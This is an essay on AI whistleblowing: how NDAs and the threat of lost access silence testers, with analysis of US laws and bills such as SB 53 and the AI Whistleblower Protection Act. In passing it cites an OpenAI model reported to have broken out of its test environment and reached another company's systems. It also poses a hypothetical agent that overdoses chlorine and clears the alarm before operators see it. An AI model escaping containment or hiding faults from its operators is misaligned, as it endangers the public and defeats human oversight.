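In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) found that companies that misreported their finances were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations if they granted more stock options to ordinary staff. Posner (2016) summarises their data, which come from 784 shareholder lawsuits at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. The options granted to ordinary staff during the misreporting averaged 1.37% of the company's shares where an employee blew the whistle and 2.44% where nobody did. Companies also granted more during the misreporting (2.49% on average) than before it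 (2.17%) or after its discovery (1.67%).

The researchers suspect that companies were paying for silence, but call their evidence "circumstantial" because they could not observe why employees kept quiet. In a published discussion of the paper, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan agreed, and called the evidence "puzzling in several respects". It could also have innocent explanations. For example, a company whose false accounts make it look successful may attract staff who want options and see nothing wrong. The study has the advantage of concerning money alone, with no confidentiality clause involved, but it provides weaker evidence of causation than the freelancer experiment.

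Its lesson applies most directly to staff with shares, such as the departing OpenAI employees who risked losing theirs. Most outside testers have no shares, and any fee is usually so small that they care more about being invited back.

The clearest account of that pressure comes from Nathan Labenz, one of roughly two dozen people who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in late 2022. He describes the experience in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 episode of his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. He found the model's safety measures very easy to defeat and could not get answers from the staff he dealt with. After asking friends in AI safety for advice, he took his concerns to an OpenAI board member. OpenAI then dropped him from the testing programme, saying he had talked to people outside it.

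Labenz had also started working with METR, an evaluation organisation with its own access. He says OpenAI told him that it could not control whom METR worked with, but would consider who those people were and whether it could trust them when deciding whether to renew METR's access. He took this as "a pretty overt threat". OpenAI may also have had an ordinary concern about secrets, since he had just discussed an unreleased model with outsiders. He was recalling events from more than two years earlier, and he now donates to AIWI, the group whose founder he was interviewing. But even if OpenAI was only concerned about secrets, an evaluator would learn that it could lose access by working with a critic.

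A small loss of this kind can deter criticism about as much as an unlikely lawsuit. Suppose a tester earns $5,000 a year from project work and thinks criticism would bring an even chance of losing three years of it. Her expected loss is $7,500, close to the $10,000 in the earlier example. Unlike the lawsuit, this loss could happen without any breach of contract.

No study has isolated this effect, for example by comparing what evaluators publish before and after a developer guarantees their access. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, says in the episode that it isn't clear whether evaluation companies may use the developers' internal whistleblowing systems, so an evaluator who wants to avoid a public dispute may have no formal way to complain privately.

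### Loyalty, reputation and self-doubt

Labenz did not talk to the press, although OpenAI had not asked him to sign an NDA when he joined. There was later some debate about whether one applied to him, but he says he knew the company didn't want him to talk, whatever the legal position. He also did not know which journalist to trust, and he worried that publicity about GPT-4 would draw still more investment into AI.

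Waiting also gave him better information. When ChatGPT came out, he saw that OpenAI had stronger safeguards than he had realised and was releasing a weaker model first. An article written a month earlier would have been unfairly harsh, though OpenAI could have prevented that by answering his questions.

People may keep to a contract they don't expect anyone to enforce because they care about their reputation. One person who signed OpenAI's exit agreement and went on to work at METR later wrote that the risk of a financial penalty had never affected their decisions. They thought the agreement probably did have some effect, because they wanted AI companies to see them as someone who keeps promises and can be trusted with confidential information. This motive may be particularly strong among evaluators, whose work requires such trust.

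Surveys of AI company staff suggest that many also doubt their own judgement. In the 2025 episode, Koch described early results from an anonymous AIWI survey of insiders at leading developers. About half had little confidence that they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious concern. None was confident that a government would understand a report and act on it, and over 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. About 55% did not know about the whistleblowing policy their company claimed to have.

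Koch did not say how many people these figures are based on, and AIWI recruited many of them through its own network, which probably overrepresents people already worried about speaking up. The answers also concern reporting, which is a more formal step than publishing a critical opinion. Even so, they suggest that people would still hold back a good deal if every NDA were removed.

AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page calling on developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes two respondents. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the company's procedures. The other expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", a fear similar to the tester's worry about not being invited back.

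AIWI says it has interviewed contractors as well as employees, but it doesn't report their answers separately. Its newer survey, developed with Coventry University, is open only to employees of six large developers. Neither survey can therefore show how contract raters or volunteer red teamers compare with permanent staff. Raters could well be the most cautious group, since they depend on their wages as employees do but are as weakly protected as outsiders, though this is a guess.

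### How uneven silence changes what the public hears

Suppose 100 people test a model, and 40 are critical of it while 60 like it. If one in ten of the critics and half of the supporters speak publicly, the public hears from 4 critics and 30 supporters. Critics then make up about 12% of the people who speak, though they were 40% of the testers.

All 34 of those people may be sincere and accurate. The distortion comes from critics and supporters speaking at different rates, not from the amount of silence. If one in ten testers in each group spoke, the public would hear from 4 critics and 6 supporters, which matches the actual share of critics among the testers. A rule that forbids everyone to discuss a model before launch is therefore less misleading, in this respect, than one under which the company reviews each post and approves praise more readily.

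Someone who knew both rates could correct the distortion by counting each critic ten times and each supporter twice. Outsiders don't know the rates, and the company may not either, since testers who hold back have little reason to tell it.

The invented rates of 12% and 40% are probably extreme. In the Glassdoor study, the new laws raised the share of one-star reviews by about 2.3 percentage points, against an average of 14.3%. That is a real change, but much smaller than the gap between the invented rates. However, the laws lifted only some of the restrictions NDAs impose, and the reviewers were anonymous, so a broad agreement could have a considerably larger effect on named testers.

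### Critics who spoke anyway

Many people sign restrictive agreements and criticise the company anyway. The Sora artists published their letter while still in OpenAI's programme, and Sarah Wynn-Williams published her memoir despite her agreement with Meta. AIWI has collected the stories of six named and 16 anonymous insiders who raised concerns at AI and other large technology companies. Ordinary workers do this too. NDAs cover 57% of the US workforce, according to research cited by Sockin and colleagues, yet about a quarter of the Glassdoor reviews in their main analysis gave the employer one or two stars.

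People sometimes speak out even when they are right to fear retaliation. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of well-known whistleblowers, covering 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act each played a part in 40–80% of cases. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and 43–57% had their career prospects harmed. At least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, which a calculation of expected harm to the whistleblower leaves out.

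The sample includes only people who spoke out successfully enough to become known, so it can't show whether most worried people eventually speak or are silenced by the same fears. At least 90% were employees of the organisation they exposed, which makes the sample a poor guide to outside testers.

And some people who say nothing critical have little to criticise, as Neel Nanda's case suggests.

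## United States laws that override confidentiality terms

No general American law lets people criticise a company after they have promised not to. Congress and the states have passed narrow laws, each of which overrides a confidentiality or non-disparagement clause only for certain speakers, recipients and subjects. Whether any of these laws protects a tester therefore depends on her legal status, whom she wants to tell and what she wants to talk about.

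Suppose the tester of Wren, the invented legal research assistant, reported that it made up court rulings in its answers to 11 of 40 questions. She then learns that the company has told investors that outside testers found no serious faults. She can take her results to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, because its rule protects any individual who reports a possible securities violation to its staff. The rule doesn't protect her if she gives the same results to a newspaper, or if the company never misled investors, however badly Wren performs.

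A law can override a confidentiality clause without protecting the person who signed it from other consequences. For example, a company that cannot sue a tester for a report may still decide not to invite her back.

### Confidential reports to the government

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 helps the widest range of people. Under its text in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, an individual is not liable under federal or state trade secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The official can be federal, state or local, so a member of Congress presumably counts. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in court papers filed under seal. It isn't limited to employees, so an unpaid tester can use it.

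The immunity requires a suspected violation of law, and a dangerous model may not violate any. It also covers only claims under trade secret law. According to a National Law Review article, claims such as breach of fiduciary duty apparently fall outside it, and a company could argue the same about a claim for breach of the NDA. Courts sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce a contract that would hide a crime from the authorities, but a tester can't be sure in advance that a judge will.

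In *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*, Grimes describes the first case in which a court granted the immunity. A dismissed manager had kept company secrets and passed some to her lawyer under a court order. The order made the case easy, so the ruling gives little guidance on what happens when somebody volunteers information.

Employers must mention the immunity in any agreement with an employee about confidential information, or refer to a policy that explains how to report suspected violations. For this purpose "employee" includes contractors and consultants, which should cover most paid testers. An employer that omits the notice can still sue, but cannot recover exemplary damages (extra damages meant to punish) or legal fees from that person under the Act. A tester who isn't given the notice still has the immunity, but may not know it.

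The SEC's rule covers a narrower subject but is more forceful. Under Rule 21F-17 (*Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations), no person may "impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible securities violation. The rule specifically forbids enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such a report, with an exception for some information covered by lawyer–client confidentiality.

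The rule protects more than employees because it refers to "an individual", as Kramer Levin's *SEC Whistleblower Protection Rule Not Restricted to Employee Whistleblowers* points out. The SEC has used it against a broker-dealer and two investment advisers that impeded their own clients, according to the National Law Review. The wording also fits an AI developer's NDA with an outside tester well. Some lawyers doubt that Congress gave the SEC the power to write such a broad rule, but a federal court in New York rejected that challenge, according to the National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024).

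The report still has to concern securities law, which forbids both listed companies and private companies selling shares from misleading investors. A safety problem therefore qualifies if the company has deceived investors about it.

A company can break the rule without silencing anyone. The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) involved about 148 employees who signed separation agreements between 2020 and 2024 in return for severance pay. Under the agreements, they could report to the SEC and take part in its investigations but gave up any award for doing so. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects in a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. It was not aware of Foot Locker ever enforcing the waiver, or of anyone holding back because of it. It still treated the waiver itself as an impediment, and Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000 without admitting the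 findings.

Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) calculates the Foot Locker penalty at $1,000 an agreement and calls it a significant decrease from many earlier penalties. The first company penalised under Rule 21F-17, the engineering contractor KBR, paid $130,000, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, a guide by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblower. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million in 2024 over releases it had asked clients to sign. Practising Law Institute's *A Continuing Enforcement Priority?* (2026) reads the Foot Locker case as a sign that the SEC still cares about such clauses. But at $1,000 an agreement, a large company could treat the fines as a minor expense, and the money goes to the US Treasury, not to the people who signed.

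### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

The SEC's rule became an issue for the AI industry in July 2024. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a 1 July letter to SEC chair Gary Gensler on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers. The letter referred to a formal complaint they had already filed.

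The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive whistleblower awards. They also alleged that the non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. They wanted the SEC to investigate the agreements and fine OpenAI for each improper one. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) reports that their lawyers also relied on the Defend Trade Secrets Act and on Sarbanes-Oxley, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting fraud.

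Not all of this fits the exit papers that Vox published. The papers made an exception for government agencies, which suggests that the allegation about consent refers to other agreements. They also barred signers from collecting money from OpenAI after going to an agency, but this may not have waived whistleblower awards, which come from a government fund. Foot Locker's clause, by contrast, waived awards from any source. Still, someone reading the papers without a lawyer might easily have concluded that reporting would earn nothing, and the SEC's reasoning in Foot Locker suggests that such discouragement matters even if nobody acts on it.

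AIWI reports that neither the SEC nor OpenAI has disclosed whether the SEC took any action on the complaint. SEC investigations are normally confidential, so the agency may have dropped the matter, looked into it and found too little, or not yet finished.

Politicians responded more visibly. Five senators wrote to Sam Altman in July about the agreements and OpenAI's safety commitments. On 1 August Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who has long worked on whistleblowing, asked the company for its revised agreements, the number of requests employees had made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and the basis and outcome of any SEC investigation in that time. The question about requests was a good one, because even one request would show that staff believed they needed permission.

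OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), published that October, covered "extended workers" as well as employees and officers, and stated that the company does not prohibit anyone from reporting to the authorities. When OpenAI (2026) announced a revised version, it named four agencies that employees may go to, including the SEC and the California Attorney General's Office. The policy still forbids revealing trade secrets except in a protected disclosure, which is a report that the law protects because of its content, its recipient and the person making it. It therefore offers little protection to someone who wants to make their concerns public.

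Even a successful complaint might not have cost OpenAI much. If 500 people signed the exit agreement, as the estimate on LessWrong suggests, and the SEC had fined OpenAI at the same rate per agreement as Foot Locker, the penalty would have been about $500,000. That is around a quarter of the value of the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo alone put at risk by refusing to sign. An order to notify former staff of their rights would probably have helped them more than the fine.

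### Laws that protect certain subjects

Four other sets of rules can protect public speech, but only on subjects that usually have little to do with how a model behaves.

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. They can discuss those conditions with each other and with journalists, and a contract can't take away that right. The Act excludes independent contractors and supervisors, so it leaves out most paid testers and many senior researchers who manage a team. It covers chatbot raters who are employees of a vendor. If several of them complain publicly that they have to read violent material for hours without breaks, the vendor generally can't punish them, even if their NDA calls working conditions confidential.

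The Act's protection is much weaker when workers criticise the product. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court held that a television station could fire technicians for disloyalty after they handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes. The technicians were in a contract dispute with the station, but the leaflets didn't mention it. An engineer who says a developer's models are unsafe for the public faces the same difficulty, but has a better case if the complaint also concerns staff safety or workload. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled that even offering workers a severance agreement with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms could break the law. The Board's view of such clauses tends to change with its membership, so workers can't assume that ruling still holds.

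The Speak Out Act of 2022 makes non-disclosure and non-disparagement clauses signed before a dispute arose unenforceable if the dispute is over sexual harassment or assault. Its main rule isn't limited to employees, so a volunteer harassed by company staff during a testing event could probably use it. A company can still ask for confidentiality in a later settlement, as far as other laws allow.

California goes further for employees. Since 2022 it has barred employers from using separation agreements or conditions of employment to prevent workers from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. A separation agreement with a non-disparagement clause must say that the worker may still discuss such acts. Other parts of the labour code protect reports of suspected lawbreaking to the government and conversations about working conditions. Employers can still protect trade secrets and confidential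 information unrelated to unlawful acts at work. A researcher at a San Francisco laboratory could therefore talk publicly about illegal discrimination, but could not rely on these rules to publish an alarming result from a lawful safety test.

The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 comes closest to protecting criticism of a product. It voids terms that forbid or penalise a customer's review or take ownership of it. It applies to "form contracts", the standard terms on which a business sells or leases goods or services without giving customers a real chance to negotiate. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce the Act. California has a similar law for consumer contracts, with penalties of up to $2,500 for a first violation and higher limits for later ones.

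A beta tester bound by standard terms may be able to use the federal Act, depending on the arrangement. A paying subscriber who clicks through extra terms to try an experimental feature has a good argument, because the company is selling her a service and she could not negotiate the terms. The Sora artists would have had a weaker argument, since they had free access to a tool that OpenAI was not yet selling. They could have replied that OpenAI sells other AI services, but the Act's wording doesn't settle whether that is enough. A tester whom the company pays is probably excluded, since the Act does not cover contracts with employees or independent contractors.

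Even if a beta tester is covered, the Act still lets a form contract forbid the disclosure of trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and a developer will argue that the behaviour of an unreleased model falls within that exception. The Act is therefore unlikely to help someone who posts clips before a launch. Once the product is on sale and any customer can see its faults, however, the Act could well defeat a term that forbids negative reviews.

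### Agreements with federal agencies

Federal agencies must also state in their NDAs that employees keep their whistleblower rights, including the right to report wrongdoing to Congress, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) or the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower cases. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice’s Nondisclosure Policies, Forms, and Agreements* (2025) traces this requirement to the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012.

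The 2012 Act does not apply to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems. Congress imposes much the same duty on it through spending laws, which bar agencies from using public money to implement or enforce an NDA that lacks the statement.

The NSA's inspector general found in August 2026 that the agency had not met this requirement. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026) reports that the agency could not supply a list of the NDAs it had written. The evaluators searched its files and found five. One mentioned whistleblower protections but lacked the current wording. The other four, which included agreements for test supervisors and members of the agency's advisory board, didn't mention them. Another five documents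 imposed secrecy without being labelled as NDAs, and they also lacked the required statement.

The NSA accepted all three of the inspector general's recommendations. Its employees take yearly training on whistleblowing, so many presumably knew their rights, and the evaluators did not examine whether the omission had kept anyone quiet. The evaluators excluded NDAs written only for people outside the government, since the spending law lets intelligence agencies adapt the wording of those agreements. The board members counted as government employees, so an academic who advises an agency should ask whether the appointment makes them one too.

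The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Use of Anti-gag Clauses* found that the nuclear regulator's NDAs with federal employees also failed to comply. If agencies with inspectors general and a statutory text to copy leave out the notice, private companies may well leave out theirs, though nobody appears to have checked how many developers' NDAs contain the trade secret notice.

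More federal workers may soon have to sign such agreements. A draft rule that New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported in May would give agencies an optional standard NDA covering internal operations, personnel matters and unpublished deliberations. By August the proposal had drawn criticism from both parties because it might discourage employees from reporting misconduct, according to Government Executive's *Watchdog* (2026).

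### Who can say what to whom

In the table below, the speaker wants to disclose confidential information about a private developer and has no special permission to do so. The ordinary user has accepted only the standard terms of a product on the market. The entries describe how far general laws override a contract. They do not cover whether the speaker would keep a job or future access.

| Speaker | To a regulator | To Congress | To the press | To the public |
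|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Employee** | Strong for suspected lawbreaking | Fair for suspected lawbreaking, if confidential; better at listed companies | Working conditions and harassment; in California, unlawful acts at work | Same subjects; product criticism mostly unprotected |
| **Contractor** | Strong for suspected lawbreaking | Fair, if confidential | Harassment; working conditions too if a vendor employs the person | Same subjects; product criticism unprotected |
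| **Paid tester** | Strong for securities violations, fair for other lawbreaking | Fair, if confidential | Harassment only | Harassment only |
| **Unpaid adviser** | Strong for securities violations, fair for other lawbreaking | Fair, if confidential | Harassment; possibly a product review under standard terms | Same as to the press |
| **Ordinary user** | Strong; the user rarely holds any secrets | Strong, for the same reason | Strong for honest reviews | Strong for honest reviews |

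Disclosures to Congress are less protected than disclosures to a regulator because the SEC's rule protects only communication with the SEC. The trade secret immunity probably covers a confidential report to a senator's office, but not testimony at a televised hearing. Employees of listed companies are better protected because Sarbanes-Oxley prohibits retaliation against them for reporting fraud to a member of Congress.

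The columns for the press and the public are nearly identical. The laws that allow someone to speak to either audience depend on the subject, and a private conversation with a journalist counts as a disclosure under an NDA even if the journalist publishes nothing.

Public criticism has the least protection for almost everyone, partly because publication cannot be undone. A regulator can act on a confidential report without revealing the company's methods to competitors. A tester who posts the same report online exposes those methods permanently, even if her suspicion turns out to be wrong. Legislators could therefore protect reports to officials with little harm to honest companies, and companies would have fought a general right to publish much harder.

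Whistleblower laws also mostly protect reports of lawbreaking, while much criticism of AI developers concerns risks that no law forbids. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They argue that it is unclear whether any existing law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. Most state laws have the same gap, but New York protects workers, including some independent contractors, from retaliation for telling a public body about a serious danger to public health or safety. California's SB 53 and several federal bills are meant to fill part of the gap for AI.

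The First Amendment gives little protection to people who break confidentiality agreements, because it restricts the government, and courts generally let private parties promise to keep quiet. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not stop a source from suing newspapers that had broken a promise to keep his name secret.

Congress could protect public disclosures by private employees, as it already does for federal employees. Federal employees who reveal a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety can be protected even when they go to the press, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release. In 2015 the Supreme Court applied this rule to Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to cancel assignments that required marshals to stay overnight in a hotel. An employee of a private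 AI developer who did the same would have no equivalent general protection.

Ordinary users have the most freedom to criticise in public, though they usually have the least undisclosed information. A tester who repeats her tests as a paying customer, as in the Wren example, gains some of that freedom because consumer law protects honest reviews. The product's terms of use and computer-misuse law may still limit how she tests it.

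## Whistleblower laws and bills written for AI in the United States

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) protects some workers who warn of AI dangers that no law forbids. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would go further, and in June 2026 two of its sponsors proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same protections. The Great American AI Act, a draft by two members of the House, contains narrower protections. None of these measures protects disclosures to the press or clearly covers unpaid testers.

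| | SB 53 (in force) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People covered** | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| **What they may report** | Catastrophic dangers; breaches of the state's AI transparency rules | Breaches of federal law involving AI; failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger"; security lapses that could allow theft | Breaches of federal AI laws |
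| **To whom** | State attorney general, federal authorities, some people inside the company | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, some people inside the company | Recipients inside and outside the company |
| **What a contract cannot do** | Prevent these reports | Waive the worker's rights or force her into arbitration first | Force her into arbitration, apparently |
| **Remedy** | Court orders and legal fees, on top of other state remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees | Remedies for retaliation |

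The defence amendment has no column because it so closely resembles the Senate bill.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies to "frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year.

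The law's whistleblower protection covers only "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include catastrophic harm, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. A red-team leader on the payroll fits this definition, but a salesperson who finds the same evidence probably doesn't. California's general whistleblower law still protects the salesperson if she reports a suspected breach of the law.

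A covered employee can make two kinds of protected report. The first concerns a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

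Many serious harms fall outside this definition. A chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice to thousands of people in separate conversations could injure far more than 50 of them without any one incident meeting the definition.

The second kind of report, about a breach of the transparency rules, is often easier to make. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and no frontier developer may make a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. If a large developer skips a test it promised in its framework, a covered employee can report this without showing that anyone might die. An expert group convened by Newsom had pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 makes such a release unlawful for large frontier developers.

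The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. The list leaves out the press, the state legislature, and California's Office of Emergency Services, although that office collects reports of critical safety incidents from companies and the public. A member of Congress might count as a "federal authority", but the law doesn't define the term.

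A developer may not write or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. If she sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can also order the company to stop while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding. The law's penalties of up to $1 million cover failures to publish, to report incidents or to follow a framework, but not retaliation.

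Developers must tell covered employees about these rights, either with a permanent workplace notice or in writing every year. This could help, since many insiders AIWI surveyed did not know about their own company's policy. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of covered employees' reports each year, which should give the first official indication of how much they use the law.

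### How California dropped contractors and unpaid advisers

SB 1047, the predecessor to SB 53, would have protected most of the people SB 53 leaves out. The California Legislature passed the bill, titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in 2024. Its definition of "employee" included contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who helped to assess or manage the risk of critical harm. They could have reported an unreasonable risk of such harm to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, even if the company had broken no law.

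Newsom vetoed SB 1047, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. Early drafts of SB 53 kept a list of protected people similar to SB 1047's, but amendments of 5 September 2025 removed contractors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing six days later, lists this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns and says that "third parties, such as red-teamers or auditors, are not protected". The final law doesn't mention unpaid advisers either.

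The same round of concessions removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis doesn't identify who wanted contractors removed. It quotes a letter in which three business groups object to special whistleblower rules for one industry, but the quoted passages don't mention contractors. The committee also warned that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions on the bill. The bill's list of supporters, which includes Anthropic and the whistleblower support group The Signals Network, is therefore poor evidence that they accepted the narrower protection.

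The final law requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how far evaluators were involved before a new model's release. The California Legislature evidently valued outside scrutiny, but the law does not protect outside evaluators who report what they find.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which also covers developers of the most powerful models, seems to have lost its worker protections before it became law. The California committee's analysis describes a 2025 version that protected employees and contractors, with a $10,000 penalty for each violation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares state laws with the Great American AI Act, names California and Illinois but not New York in its detailed description of similar whistleblower provisions.

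New York's general labour law partly makes up for this, since it covers some independent contractors and protects reports of serious public dangers even when no law has been broken. Workers usually have to try to tell their employer first. A paid red teamer in New York may therefore be better protected under this law, which doesn't mention AI, than she would be under California's SB 53. An unpaid red teamer probably has no protection under the New York law, since it covers people who work for pay.

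The Illinois bill, SB 315, resembles SB 53. It would require developers to inform covered employees of their rights and give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Unlike SB 53, it would also require independent audits of large developers. By June 2026, the state legislature had passed the bill and it was awaiting the governor's signature.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, has six sponsors from both parties, led by Chuck Grassley. It would bar employers from retaliating against anyone who reports an "AI violation" or a security weakness that could let somebody steal advanced AI technology.

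An AI violation can be a breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The worker only has to reasonably believe that there is such a failure. Strictly, though, she must be reporting the company's poor response and not just the danger, so a tester who went to a regulator on the day she found a fault would have a weaker case than one who had told the company and seen it do nothing.

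The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. A federal appeals court considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was in the case of Teresa Chambers, a police chief who had told a newspaper that understaffing endangered the public. By these criteria, a documented fault in a product due for release next month would probably qualify, but a general fear that AI may one day escape human control probably would not. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the courts have never required a catastrophe, which makes the standard considerably broader than California's.

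The bill covers independent contractors as well as employees, but only against an "employer", which it defines as someone who pays them "any compensation" for work. This excludes most volunteers. A tester who receives free use of a model in return for her reports could argue that this is compensation, but the bill doesn't settle the point. An employee of a third-party evaluator such as METR would be protected against METR, but not obviously against a developer that ended METR's access in response to her report.

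Workers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also report inside the company, to a supervisor or anyone with the power to investigate. The U.S. Senate text protects "any lawful act" of providing information, so a company could argue that a tester lost her protection by copying files she had no right to take.

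No contract could waive these rights, and a company could not force a worker into arbitration before she sought relief. But while SB 53 forbids companies to give covered employees an NDA that appears to prohibit such reports, this bill does not. It also doesn't require companies to tell workers about their rights, so a tester who has read only her contract might never learn that she could ignore part of it.

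The bill's remedies are more generous than California's. A worker who won would get her position back, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and her legal costs. A contractor who lost $10,000 of project work would receive $20,000 before interest. A worker would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a jury in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The bill allows up to six years to go to court, but it also adopts the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law that gives workers 90 days to complain to the department, so a worker who waited longer than 90 days might be too late.

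### The defence amendment and the Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor, offered the amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act. Sayidali and colleagues describe its protections as nearly identical to those of S. 1792, but say it adds coverage for contractors. S. 1792 already covers independent contractors, so this improvement is smaller than it sounds. The amendment's main advantage was that it was attached to a bill that Congress passes every year and would almost certainly pass again.

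The Great American AI Act is a much larger package, covering matters from cybersecurity to mass layoffs. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft on 4 June 2026 to get comments before introducing a bill (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, the draft would prohibit AI companies from retaliating against employees who lawfully report violations of federal AI laws. It would not require the notices or anonymous channels that SB 53 does.

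The protection may be somewhat broader than that summary suggests. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft incorporates provisions from several bipartisan bills, including some on whistleblowers. If the draft takes its definition of a violation from S. 1792, it could also protect employees who report some dangers that are not illegal.

The draft could also weaken existing protection. For three years it would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development, and DLA Piper thinks this could displace the state frontier laws. It is unclear whether SB 53's whistleblower rules would survive, since they regulate employment but apply only to AI developers. General laws, including New York's labour law, would remain in force. If SB 53's rules fell, a safety researcher in San Francisco might lose her explicit right to report a catastrophic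 danger that breaks no law, and gain only a right to report breaches of federal law.

### An unpaid tester who finds a lawful danger

Suppose a water engineer volunteers to test Heron, an invented AI agent that runs water-treatment plants. She finds that it sometimes adds far too much chlorine and clears the alarm before the operator sees it. She estimates that a bad failure could seriously injure 20 people in a small town. The company knows about the fault but plans to launch Heron next month with a warning in the manual, and no law forbids the launch.

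She tells the California attorney general's office, then a member of Congress, and finally a newspaper. The company drops her from the programme and threatens to sue her for breaking her NDA.

SB 53 doesn't help the engineer, because she is not an employee. Even a member of the company's own safety team would struggle to use the law's rule on catastrophic dangers, since 20 potential injuries is well below the threshold. The engineer could use the public channel at the Office of Emergency Services, but it takes reports of incidents, and nobody has been hurt. The office doesn't have to review reports from the public, and making one wouldn't protect her against the company.

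The AI Whistleblower Protection Act comes closer to protecting her. The danger is specific, serious and near, and she could reasonably believe that a warning in a manual is not an appropriate response. The attorney general's office is a law enforcement agency, and the bill does not limit that term to federal agencies, so her first two reports would probably qualify. But the company doesn't pay her, so under the bill it is not her employer and she has no claim against it. If it had paid her $500 for the work, she could have sought reinstatement, double her lost fees and her legal costs.

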